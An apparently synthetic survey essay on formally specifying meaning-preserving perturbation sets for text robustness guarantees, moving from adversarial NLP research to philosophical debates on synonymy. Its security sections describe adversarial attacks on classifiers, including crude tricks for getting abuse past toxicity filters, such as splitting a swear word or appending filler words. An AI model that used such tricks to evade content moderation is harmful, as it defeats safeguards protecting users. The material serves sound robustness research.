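# Whether meaning-preserving changes to text can be formally specified

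## What a robustness guarantee for text must specify

In machine learning, a system is robust if it gives the same output when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For a system that reads text, most of those changes are in wording. People make the same request with typos, odd capitals, slang or rearranged sentences, and these differences affect what language models output. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a software tool that makes such changes to test inputs, cites measurements by Romanou and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models.

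Testing finds failures like these one at a time. A robustness guarantee makes the stronger claim that no failure exists within a stated set of inputs. Researchers can prove such claims about neural networks, but only after someone has formally defined the set. For text, the desired set is easy to describe informally as "everything that says the same thing", but nobody has yet given a formal definition that matches this description.

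### The property and its parts

A wrong reply to the question "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" could hurt someone. The example comes from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to prove properties of language classifiers. Suppose a pharmacy's chat assistant has a component f that decides whether a question calls for a warning. The right label for this question, x, is "warn", and f returns it.

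The pharmacy does not care about that one string of characters. It wants "warn" for everyone who asks the same thing. So its engineers name a set of altered inputs, the perturbation set S(x), and demand that

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in S(x).

This is the robustness property, and a certificate is a proof that it holds for one input x. A guarantee about the whole assistant therefore needs a separate certificate for each of many questions.

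*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) defines robustness in terms of formal verification, which proves programs correct. A verification problem consists of a system, the environment it runs in, and a specification it must meet. Here the system is the classifier and the environment is an adversary who alters inputs. The adversary wins by finding an input x* that belongs to a class of admissible inputs, lies within a set distance of x, and changes the classifier's behaviour by at least a set amount. The first two conditions together define S(x).

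The adversary can be hypothetical. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give testing how ordinary systems behave in the worst case as one reason to consider an adversary. They also say that every claim of robustness must come with a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. For text, researchers usually state the capabilities as a perturbation set.

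A verifier is the program that searches for the proof. Given the network, a region of possible inputs and the outputs to check for, it tries to determine whether any input in the region can produce one of those outputs. Some verifiers always reach an answer, while faster ones sometimes return "unknown". An attack that finds a bad x' shows that the worst case is at least that bad, whereas a certificate shows that it is no worse than some limit (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*).

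All of this takes S(x) as given. If the engineers put the wrong sentences in that set, the verifier can still return a valid proof, but the proof will be about a set they didn't intend.

### Why images had a usable default

Researchers developed most of these methods on images, where a workable S(x) was easy to define. A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, so one can measure the distance between two images. The most popular measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. For a small number ε, S(x) is then the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Mathematicians call this set an ℓ∞ ball around x.

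Researchers have used the norm ball as a stand-in for a set that is harder to define. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define S(x) informally as the examples "considered to be equivalent" to x, and add that for many real-world changes such a set is virtually impossible to write down as equations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a set that captures perceptual similarity, but used the ℓ∞ ball as a natural substitute and left better notions to future research. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also uses a ball, on the grounds that "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously.

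The stand-in rests on the assumption, stated by Carlini and colleagues, that small changes under the chosen measure do not alter the input's true class. This is hard to dispute for very small ε, because viewers who cannot see any difference between two pictures will give them the same name.

The assumption fails for larger ε. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using a classifier of handwritten digits with a certificate for ε = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. For 87% of test images, the proof guaranteed the correct digit under any change within that limit. The researchers then altered images by hand, staying within the limit, until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on only 12% of these images. The proof was valid, since it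 guaranteed only that the answer would not change, but the ball contained pictures of other digits, for which the answer should have changed.

Shrinking ε far enough removes the other digits from the ball, but it also excludes more of the changes that any viewer would ignore, such as a slight rotation, which changes many pixel values by a large amount. So even for images the default is only a rough fit. It was usable because it does little harm over a range of small ε.

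### Why text has none

Text is a sequence of separate symbols, with nothing halfway between "wine" and "water", so a reader can see even the smallest edit. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), who built one of the early word-replacement attacks, point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that attacks on images depend on changes no viewer notices, whereas in language every change is perceptible and replacing one word can drastically alter a document's meaning.

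In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ask what an adversarial example in text could be, if two different texts can always be told apart. Even a one-word change can alter the meaning, as when "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" becomes "a winter's day" and the compliment turns into something else. With images, one could argue that the content has not changed because the viewer sees no change. A guarantee for text must instead rest on a judgement that two visibly different texts mean the same, which is much harder to turn into a formula.

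A guarantee based on distance also misses paraphrases that are far from the original text. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) consider a classifier of film reviews with a proof that covers "the movie was good" and its word-by-word variants, such as "the film was nice". The proof does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses much the same verdict in entirely different words.

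One possible fix is to measure distance between vectors that represent the texts, rather than between the texts themselves. An embedding is a learned map from a word or sentence to a vector, a list of numbers, and is meant to place similar meanings close together. The allowed changes can then be defined by a ball around the vector for x, as with images. But embeddings are learned largely from which words appear together, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that "good" and "bad" often end up close to each other. Also, usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a ball correspond to any sentence, a problem Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap.

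Much recent work on large language models no longer limits the adversary by distance. Schwinn and colleagues recount that earlier researchers used pixel norms or edit counts because these are well defined and a program can enforce them. Newer threat models let the adversary type anything. This is realistic for attacks on chatbots, but it leaves no useful property to verify. If S(x) contains every possible text, the property requires f to give them all the same label, which would make f useless as a classifier.

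### Two ways for the set to be wrong

For now, let S*(x) be the ideal set, which contains exactly the texts that preserve the meaning of x. (Preserving the correct label or the writer's purpose instead would give a different set.) An actual set S(x) can differ from S*(x) in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it contains texts outside S*(x), in which case the property may require the same answer where a different one is right. It is under-inclusive if it omits texts in S*(x), in which case a user may phrase the question in a way the certificate does not cover. The two errors are independent, and a badly chosen set has both.

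The painkiller question shows how easily that happens.

| Text | Asks the same thing? | Relation to the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine? | (the original, x) | |
| Can I safely take these painkillers with a glass of wine? | Yes | New opening, same ending |
| Is it OK to have a glass of wine while taking these painkillers? | Yes | Parts in a new order |
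| Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water? | No | One word changed |
| Am I OK having one vino while on my pain pills? | Yes | No word in common |

A guarantee could limit edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Turning "wine" into "water" takes three edits, while turning the original into "Can I safely take these painkillers with a glass of wine?", a very mild paraphrase, takes at least six. Any limit of three or more therefore over-includes by admitting the question about water, and any limit below six under-includes by excluding the paraphrase. No limit avoids both errors, because edit distance places the question about water closer to the original than the paraphrase.

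A synonym list is better at excluding changes in meaning. No sensible list gives "water" as a synonym for "wine", so it excludes the near-copy. But swapping words one for one keeps the sentence at twelve words, so the list misses all three good rewordings in the table, which have eleven, thirteen and eleven. It does cover "Is it safe to take these analgesics with a glass of wine?" and similar substitutions, which is useful, but these are a small part of how people vary their wording.

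Casadio and colleagues survey existing proofs for sets of this sort: Jia and colleagues certified classifiers against word substitutions in 2019, Huang and colleagues against changes of characters and words in the same year, and Welbl and colleagues against word deletions in 2020. All three used interval bound propagation, which carries an upper and a lower limit for every number through the network, so that one pass covers the whole set. Some such shortcut is necessary because a sentence with six replaceable words and four synonyms for each already has 15,625 versions. Researchers chose these sets because a program can list or bound their members, but the members do not necessarily mean the same thing, even when the synonym lists are compiled carefully. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Jia and colleagues found that a swap as slight as "good" for "best" can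 change the right answer.

### Who decides, and how strong a promise

Deciding which texts belong to S*(x) requires a judge. The literature uses an oracle, an idealised judge that never errs. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's oracle solves the task correctly for every text that belongs to the task and rejects all others. Tramèr and colleagues use a similar oracle, which assigns each input its true label or a "garbage" class. In experiments, a panel of people stands in for the oracle, but replacing it in a proof is harder because a verifier needs a description of the set that it can compute with, and defining the set as whatever the oracle accepts does not provide one.

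The word "every" in the property makes it a worst-case guarantee. A weaker, distributional guarantee promises only that failures are rare among rewordings drawn at random from a stated distribution. The two can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Rare failures may still be acceptable where nobody is deliberately looking for them. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for random changes to prompts, including stray invisible characters and a fixed collection of 200 alternative layouts. These are among the most harmless changes one can make to text. If the distribution is meant to cover real paraphrases, somebody must still define which texts count as paraphrases.

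Current work treats the formal specification of meaning-preserving changes as an open problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a 2026 work on how models respond to variations in their input, lists the complete formalisation of robustness for discrete inputs as unsolved and finds no adequate mathematical model of changes that act on meaning. Casadio and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rewordings they generate are similar in meaning to the originals, but concede that meaning can be subjective and depend on context, which may make a precise definition of similarity impossible. *perturber* defines 68 kinds of change individually, and its developers measure how well each preserves meaning instead of assuming that it does. These measurements led them to two defects in their own code.

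Measuring helps, but a verifier still needs a set S(x) of the texts that count as meaning the same as x. Researchers have proposed defining this set by a minimum similarity score, the output of a paraphrase model, a test of whether each text follows from the other, or a shared logical formula. Which of these definitions, if any, matches "says the same thing"?

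## Preserving the label, the meaning or the intent

Researchers may require a changed text to preserve the correct answer to the task, the meaning of the original, or the writer's purpose, and they do not always make clear which condition they have in mind. A text that belongs in the perturbation set under one condition may be an error under another.

### Three definitions

Label preservation depends on the task. Let g(x) be the correct answer to the task for text x. Then an altered text x' preserves the label of x if g(x') = g(x). For example, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) requires an altered sentence to keep its original sentiment "from the perspective of a human reader".

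Many attacks fail to preserve the label. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, five workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5. A text counted as keeping its label if the median rating fell on the correct side of 3. About 81% of the abuse detection texts kept their label, but only about half of the sentiment analysis texts did. In one failure, the attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

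*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) shows that training a paraphrase model to fool a classifier can make it less likely to preserve a text's label. In a small human check, the model's paraphrases kept the correct label every time before this training. Afterwards, the model fooled the classifier about eight times as often, but only 59% of its adversarial texts kept their label.

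Label preservation alone is a very loose condition, since all favourable film reviews share a label. Researchers therefore also limit how far x' may differ from x, usually by requiring a high similarity score. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) reports that human annotators often give texts that meet this requirement a different label from the original. To prevent this, its method accepts a new phrase only if the phrase is sufficiently more likely in texts of the original class than in texts of other classes. But comparing those likelihoods classifies the phrase, so this definition of the set includes a small classifier.

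A change preserves meaning if the new text says the same thing as the original, regardless of the task. If m(x) is what x says, the condition is m(x') = m(x). *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) cites a common definition of paraphrases as sentences or phrases that "use different wording to convey the same meaning", but objects that this leaves "meaning" unclear. Morris and colleagues ask human judges to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that a change preserves the meaning, and accept changes that average at least 4. They advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words, as the questions about wine and water do.

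Intent preservation depends on the writer and their purpose. A text x' preserves the intent of x if the same writer, in the same situation, could send x' instead and achieve the same purpose. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant, "I've just had two of these painkillers and my friends are opening a bottle of wine." The customer hasn't asked whether it is safe to drink but probably wants to know, so the assistant should give the same warning as if they had asked directly.

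### Why none of them implies another

An edit can preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning or intent. Changing the review "A dull thriller that wastes its Lisbon setting" to "A dull romance that wastes its Tokyo setting" keeps the sentiment label negative but changes the facts. If the writer wanted to warn people about one particular film, the new version no longer does that.

Two texts with the same meaning must have the same label if the correct label depends only on meaning, that is, if g(x) = h(m(x)) for some rule h. In some tasks, the label also depends on something else, such as who wrote the text. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of security datasets, including one of product reviews labelled by whether a person or a computer wrote them. If a computer faithfully rewords a human review, the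 two texts have the same meaning but different labels.

Even where the assumption holds, texts that are merely close in meaning can have different labels. In an annotation study by Casadio and colleagues, people judged two such questions close in meaning. Both begin by supposing that a computer can feel emotions, but one continues "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" and the other "does that make it a machine or a person". The task is to detect users who are asking whether they are talking to a machine. A user who writes "you" is asking that, while a user who writes "it" is asking a general question about computers. The label depends on this one pronoun, which has little effect on how similar the questions seem overall.

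Casadio and colleagues also list "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as two forms of one query. The user's purpose is the same, but the questions differ in meaning, because a truthful chatbot must answer yes to the first and no to the second. They share a label for a component that detects questions about identity, but not for a system that outputs only "yes" or "no".

Finally, two texts with the same meaning can differ in how well they serve a purpose. A fraudster's email makes the same false claims in clumsy English as in good English, but recipients are more likely to distrust the clumsy version. Identical texts can also have different purposes. "Which cleaning products must never be mixed?" may come from a careful parent or from someone who wants to make a toxic gas. A definition of intent preservation therefore has to refer to something outside the text, which a system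 may not be able to infer from the text.

### A criterion for translation

A translation system has no fixed list of labels, and many different outputs can be correct. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares meaning before and after the attack in both the input and the output. A successful attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. Michel, Li and colleagues expect a good system to give equivalent translations of equivalent sentences, so a large change in the output is a fault only if the input still means the same. Without the condition on the input, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack, even against a system that translates both correctly.

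They express this criterion with two similarity scores, which here run from 0 to 1. The source score s_src(x, x') compares the original sentence with the changed one. The target score s_tgt compares a translation with a reference translation y. If the system translates x as t and x' as t', the relative loss in the output is

d = (s_tgt(y, t) − s_tgt(y, t')) / s_tgt(y, t),

or 0 if the translation has not become worse. The attack succeeds if s_src + d is greater than 1, which is the same as d > 1 − s_src. In words, the change has damaged the translation more than it has damaged the source sentence.

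Suppose the target score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so that d = 0.5. If the source score is 0.8, the total is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If the source score is only 0.3, the total is 0.8 and the attack fails, because the attacker has largely written a different sentence.

Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard for these scores. Their scale runs from 0, for sentences with completely different meanings, to 5, for well-formed sentences that mean essentially the same thing. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, they also chose an automatic substitute called chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters two sentences share. It agreed better with human ratings than the two more common scores they tried.

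In their experiments, each attack replaced one word. The averages for one French-to-English system show how the criterion separates the attacks:

| How the attack chose the new word | Source score | Loss in output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the vocabulary | 0.74 | 0.26 | just under 1 |
| One of the ten nearest words in embedding space | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

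Only the typos pass. Some of their advantage may come from chrF itself, since a word with two letters swapped still shares most of its characters with the original.

The criterion is used to grade attacks, and getting a perturbation set from it still requires choosing a minimum source score. That choice matters even more for classifiers, because their answers are either right or wrong. If x had the right label and x' gets a wrong one, d is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 if x' is at all similar to x. Michel and colleagues say their framework extends to classification if one adapts the threshold, but then the choice of threshold determines which changes count as preserving meaning.

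### What real attackers need to preserve

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that security research should derive the allowed changes from what real attackers want and can do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep that match watchable, but can crop the picture or add a border because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can write any email that delivers an advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product whose attackers would need their altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

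They demonstrated the difference on a well-known classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small pixel changes. Their attack made large changes to the background only and left the digit readable. The classifier had no robustness to this attack.

The streamer has to preserve the content of one particular broadcast, which is close to preserving meaning, while the spammer has to preserve a purpose. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between a spammer who needs to get one particular message through the filter and one who is satisfied with any message. If any message will do, there is no original text x to compare x' with, so the property f(x') = f(x) can't be applied. The defender wants a filter that never misses spam, meaning any email that carries an advertisement.

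Research on text borrowed the idea of an imperceptible change from work on images. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates two senses of the word. Some attacks make changes that are hard to see, such as typos, while others try to leave the meaning unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that imperceptibility is the wrong requirement for security, because someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still convey it, and doesn't care how many changes this takes.

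Chen and colleagues give the example of a vulgar sentence about a toaster. A synonym-swapping attack from the research literature changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which turned the sentence into nonsense. A real attacker would just put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. Chen and colleagues therefore give first priority to fooling the detector, preserving the malicious content and needing few attempts, and second priority to small edits and good grammar.

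Human ratings support this order. Annotators rated how well altered toxic texts preserved the malicious content, on a scale from 0 to 2. A set of crude tricks that Chen and colleagues compiled scored 1.98, while BERT-Attack, which replaces words with the help of a language model, scored 0.35. Chen and colleagues call what the attacker preserves "adversarial meaning", but it is closer to intent as defined above. Adding "peace peace peace" to an insult changes what the message literally says, but the message still insults its target.

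Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, object that some attackers have to fool people as well as the filter. A fake review fails if readers can tell that a computer wrote or altered it. Chen and colleagues partly agree, saying that spam and fake news work better when fluent. Because the reader never sees the original, such attackers need a text that doesn't arouse suspicion, not necessarily one close to the original. Word-swapping attacks also often arouse suspicion. Tonni and colleagues cite an experiment by Morris and colleagues in which judges correctly identified 69.2% of the film-review sentences altered by one such attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

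### Edits that should change the answer

A good perturbation set must also leave out changes that call for a different output. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write such changes for ten datasets. A contrast set is a sample of texts x' within a distance ε of an original text x, each with its correct label y', which typically differs from the label of x. They had no satisfactory formula for the distance between texts, so they relied on the experts to judge which edits were small. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, since an adversary tries to change the system's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The writer of a contrast set changes the correct answer and checks whether the system's answer changes with it.

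In one film review, an expert changed "promising" to "perfect" and "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and made a few similar edits, turning a negative review into a positive one. A classifier with 93.8% accuracy on the original test reviews reached 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right 77.8% of the time. The researchers judged at least 100 pairs themselves and scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews were not harder for them to judge.

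A contrast set can show that a perturbation set is over-inclusive. If S(x) contains an edited review whose correct label has changed, a certificate for x guarantees that the model misclassifies one of the two reviews, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Finding no such review is much weaker evidence that S(x) is sound, because nobody can write down every text near x. The edits are also hard to automate because, as Gardner and colleagues note, this would in most cases require a model that can already do the task.

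The lists also don't transfer from one task to another. In a dataset about the order of events, an expert changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reversed the correct answer. But a sentiment classifier should give both versions the same label.

### Choosing a target

Changes to different parts of a question-answering system's input may need to preserve different things. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) tests reading comprehension systems by adding a sentence to the end of the passage. The new sentence may share many words with the question but must not contradict the correct answer. It adds information to the passage but should not change the answer, so preserving the label is enough for the passage. Preserving the label is a poor target for changes to the question, because questions with different meanings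 can have the same answer. "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and "Who wrote *Macbeth*?" have the same answer only because Shakespeare wrote both plays.

| System | Target that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | Label | Only the verdict matters, so names, plot and setting may change. The set still needs a limit on how far a text may stray, or it will contain every review with the same verdict. |
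| Question-answering system | Meaning for the question, label for the passage | Questions with the same purpose can have opposite answers, and unrelated questions can share an answer by chance. The passage may change in any way that leaves the answer correct. |
| Safety filter | Intent | An attacker will accept any wording that achieves the purpose. A set based on literal meaning would miss indirect requests. |

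## Whether two different sentences can mean exactly the same

The condition m(x') = m(x) is useful only if two different texts can have the same meaning. Several philosophers doubted that they can. Most of the classic arguments appeared between 1947 and 1960 and concern synonymy, which is sameness of meaning between two words or sentences. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, set aside poetic quality and mental associations, since no two expressions match in those. He considered only "cognitive" synonymy, which is roughly sameness in the part of meaning that bears on whether a statement is true.

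### The substitution test

Substitution is a natural test for synonymy. By this test, two expressions are synonymous if either can replace the other in every sentence without changing whether the sentence is true. Leibniz's phrase for this condition is *salva veritate* ("with truth preserved").

*Synonymity* (Linsky, 1967) gives an argument by the philosopher Benson Mates about replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym. The argument assumes that the meanings of a sentence's words determine the meaning of the sentence, and that two sentences with the same meaning are either both true or both false. If both assumptions hold, the replacement can't change the sentence's meaning, and so can't change whether it is true.

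Yet replacing a word with an ordinary synonym can make a true sentence false. "'Painkiller' has ten letters" is true, but "'Analgesic' has ten letters" is false. Quine was willing to set such cases aside by treating a quoted word as an indivisible name. Linsky doubts that this covers every case, because replacing "Brothers" with "Male Siblings" in "*The Brothers Karamazov* is a novel by Dostoevsky" also makes a true sentence false, and a title is not a single word.

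Linsky's more serious example has no quotation marks or titles. Jones may want to know whether a bachelor is an unmarried man, but he surely doesn't want to know whether a bachelor is a bachelor. Similarly, a customer at the pharmacy from the earlier sections could sensibly ask the assistant "Is an analgesic a painkiller?", but a program that swaps synonyms would turn this into "Is a painkiller a painkiller?"

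The test can also be too lenient. Quine considers a language that can express ordinary scientific facts but has no words such as "necessarily". In that language, any two descriptions that are true of the same things pass the test. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass, although they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" separates them, because it is necessary that creatures with hearts have hearts, but not that they have kidneys. But "necessarily" must then mean something like "true because of what the words mean", which is close to the idea the test was supposed to explain.

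### Carnap's formal definition

Rudolf Carnap proposed a more exact definition in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He began with L-equivalence, which extends logical equivalence to parts of sentences. Two names a and b are L-equivalent if the rules of the language alone guarantee that a = b, and two predicates are if those rules guarantee that they are true of the same things. L-equivalence is too coarse for whole sentences because it makes all logical truths equivalent.

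Carnap therefore also compared structure. Two expressions are intensionally isomorphic if they are built in the same way and their corresponding parts are L-equivalent. In Linsky's account of Carnap's example, "2 + 5" and "II sum V" are isomorphic because "2" matches "II", "5" matches "V", and "+" matches "sum". The numeral "7" is L-equivalent to both expressions but isomorphic to neither, since it has no parts to match theirs.

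A perturbation set based on this definition would leave out most paraphrases. For example, it would not let "Can I safely take these painkillers?" replace "Is it safe to take these painkillers?", because the two sentences are built differently. It would mostly admit word-for-word replacements, which synonym lists already cover.

Carnap's definition also counts some sentences as synonymous when they differ in meaning. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, imagined a language with two basic predicates for positive whole numbers. Pn means that n is less than 3. Qn means that there are positive whole numbers x, y and z for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. By Fermat's Last Theorem, which Church assumed for the example and Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, both predicates are true only of 1 and 2. They are therefore L-equivalent, so the definition allows one to replace the other.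 But someone who doesn't know the theorem could believe that Q is true of some number of which P is false. Replacing Q with P in a report of that belief would attribute to them the absurd belief that P is true of some number of which P is false.

To fix this, Church required the matching parts to be synonymous, not just L-equivalent, and let a single word replace a longer phrase with the same meaning. He called the result "synonymous isomorphism". It explains when sentences are synonymous if one already knows which of their parts are synonymous. Church expected the rules of a language to settle that, which is reasonable for a language that logicians construct. For English, he had to stipulate that "fortnight" means "a period of fourteen days" and not "a period of two weeks", because dictionaries disagreed or didn't say.

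### Mates's counterexample

Mates (1950) argued that Carnap's definition fails even when the parts are as close in meaning as anyone could want. Rattan and Durand (2022), in *Mates and the hierarchy*, work through the argument with an example from Hilary Putnam, who assumed for illustration that "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are synonyms. Consider two sentences:

- Whoever believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are Greeks.
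- Whoever believes that all Greeks are Greeks believes that all Greeks are Hellenes.

If two words are synonyms, exchanging them should not change a sentence's meaning. "Nobody doubts that whoever believes A believes A" seems true, because the claim after "that" merely repeats itself. Let B stand for A with one word replaced by a supposed synonym. "Nobody doubts that whoever believes A believes B" is false if even one person doubts that everyone who believes A believes B. Such a person is easy to imagine, so exchanging supposed synonyms can turn a truth into a falsehood, which the substitution test forbids.

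The argument needs the outer layer because a defender of synonymy can insist that believing all Greeks are Greeks is the same as believing all Greeks are Hellenes, which would make both listed sentences true. Someone could still doubt the second sentence, though, and the outer layer is about what people doubt. The argument also doesn't depend on these particular words. Mates held that any adequate definition of synonymy would face the same difficulty, and Putnam concluded that, taken at face value, the argument would leave no two different terms synonymous.

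Putnam (1954) avoided that conclusion by adding a condition to Carnap's definition. Synonymous sentences must also have the same logical structure, which includes the pattern of repeated words. "All Greeks are Greeks" has the form "All F are F", while "All Greeks are Hellenes" has the form "All F are G". The two sentences can therefore differ in meaning even if "Greeks" and "Hellenes" do not.

A program could easily check this condition. It would reject changing "Is an analgesic a painkiller?" to "Is a painkiller a painkiller?", because the new question repeats a word. But it would also reject changing "I took a painkiller and the painkiller made me dizzy" to "I took a painkiller and the analgesic made me dizzy", which seems harmless.

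Church thought no such repair was necessary, because the doubt that Mates described was really about words. He used the sentences "The seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a fortnight" and "The seventh consulate of Marius lasted less than a period of fourteen days". German has no single word for "fortnight", so both have the same German translation. Suppose someone claims that Mates doubts whether everyone who believes the first believes the second, but doesn't doubt whether everyone who believes the first believes the first. Translated into German, this claim has Mates both doubting and not doubting the same thing. Church argued that the choice of language can't affect whether the reasoning is sound, so Mates must have been mistaken about his own doubt. According to Church, Mates doubted whether the English phrase "believes that … a period of fourteen days" applies to everyone to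 whom "believes that … a fortnight" applies.

This reply depends on the translation being accurate. Someone who thinks that "fortnight" differs slightly in meaning from "a period of fourteen days" will say that the German sentence has lost the difference. Church answered that German can express everything "fortnight" expresses, and called the word a "dispensable linguistic luxury". His answer is plausible for "fortnight", but it is itself a judgement about sameness of meaning, so the translation test can't replace such judgements.

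Rattan and Durand defend a different solution, in which synonymy comes in several strengths. They build on Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, the way it presents that thing. In a report of someone's belief, the words refer to senses, so there must also be ways of presenting a sense. "Greeks" and "Hellenes" can have the same ordinary sense but differ at this higher level. The difference matters only in sentences about what people think about other people's beliefs. The weakest kind of synonymy requires the same ordinary sense, and the strongest requires a match at every level.

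Mates's argument counts against replacing words freely in every possible sentence, but the specification behind a robustness guarantee can cover fewer sentences. For example, a specification for a pharmacy's assistant could leave out sentences that contain one report of belief inside another, since few questions to the assistant have that form.

### Goodman's argument that no two words are synonymous

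Nelson Goodman (1949) reached a more radical conclusion without mentioning beliefs. He wanted to explain meaning using only words and the things they apply to. Linsky explains that the things alone are not enough, because "centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing yet differ in meaning. Goodman therefore also considered compounds such as "centaur picture" and "unicorn picture", which apply to different things because some centaur pictures are not unicorn pictures. On his account, two terms have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and each pair of matching compounds does too.

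He then found a kind of compound that distinguishes any two terms P and Q. The written phrase "a P that is not a Q" is a P-description but not a Q-description. The compounds "P-description" and "Q-description" therefore apply to different things, so P and Q differ in meaning. The argument works for any two words, so it applies to "groundhog" and "woodchuck" as much as to "centaur" and "unicorn".

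Goodman's conclusion follows only if synonyms must match in every compound, and if the phrase "a groundhog that is not a woodchuck" describes a groundhog but not a woodchuck. A critic can reject the second assumption because, if the words are synonyms, the phrase contradicts itself, and it is odd to say that it describes one animal and not the other. It seems to be a "groundhog-description" because of where the word "groundhog" appears in it. *A reconception of meaning* similarly objects that the proof amounts to accepting tests on quoted words, which Goodman himself rejected. Different words always fail such tests, as "painkiller" and "analgesic" did.

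One can also reject the first assumption. Linsky reports that "ordinary-language" philosophers, who studied how people use words, could not believe that every entry in a dictionary of synonyms is wrong. On their view, people who call two words synonymous mean that the words are interchangeable for certain purposes, in the contexts that matter to the discussion. Goodman's argument would then show only that no two words are interchangeable for all purposes.

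### Quine's circle of definitions

Quine's 1951 argument is about explanation. It mainly targeted the idea of an analytic statement, one that is true because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example and contrasts it with "Pediatricians are rich", whose truth also depends on how wealthy pediatricians are.

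Some analytic statements are truths of logic, such as "No unmarried man is married". Others, such as "No bachelor is married", become truths of logic when one replaces a word with a synonym. To explain analyticity, one must therefore explain synonymy, and Quine examined several ways of doing so:

1. One could appeal to definitions. But a dictionary-maker who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions with the same meaning, so the definition can't be what makes them synonymous.
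2. One could appeal to substitution. But the test is strict enough only in a language with a word like "necessarily", which one can understand only by already understanding "analytic".
3. One could construct an artificial language with explicit rules that list its analytic statements. But such a list only picks out some set K of statements. It doesn't explain what it means to call the members of K analytic, when one could have listed any other set instead.

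Each route either assumes synonymy or leads back to analyticity. Quine concluded that nobody had drawn a boundary between analytic statements and the rest, and that believing such a boundary existed was an article of faith. He made an exception for new abbreviations, which mean the same as the longer expressions because someone created them for that purpose.

The third point applies directly to software. A verifier can prove that every text on a list has a given property, but the list contains no reason for counting those texts as equivalent to x.

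Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, replied that a notion can be real even if nobody has defined it the way Quine demanded. People who use the word "analytic" largely agree about which statements it applies to, including ones nobody taught them to classify. This would be hard to explain if the word marked no distinction. Grice and Strawson also pointed out that other families of words, such as "morally wrong" and "blameworthy", can be defined only in terms of each other, and few people would call those meaningless.

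They added that anyone who calls sameness of meaning senseless must say the same of meaning itself. If a sentence has a meaning, it makes sense to ask what it means. Two sentences are then synonymous if every true answer to that question about one is also a true answer about the other. They didn't claim that this definition clarifies anything.

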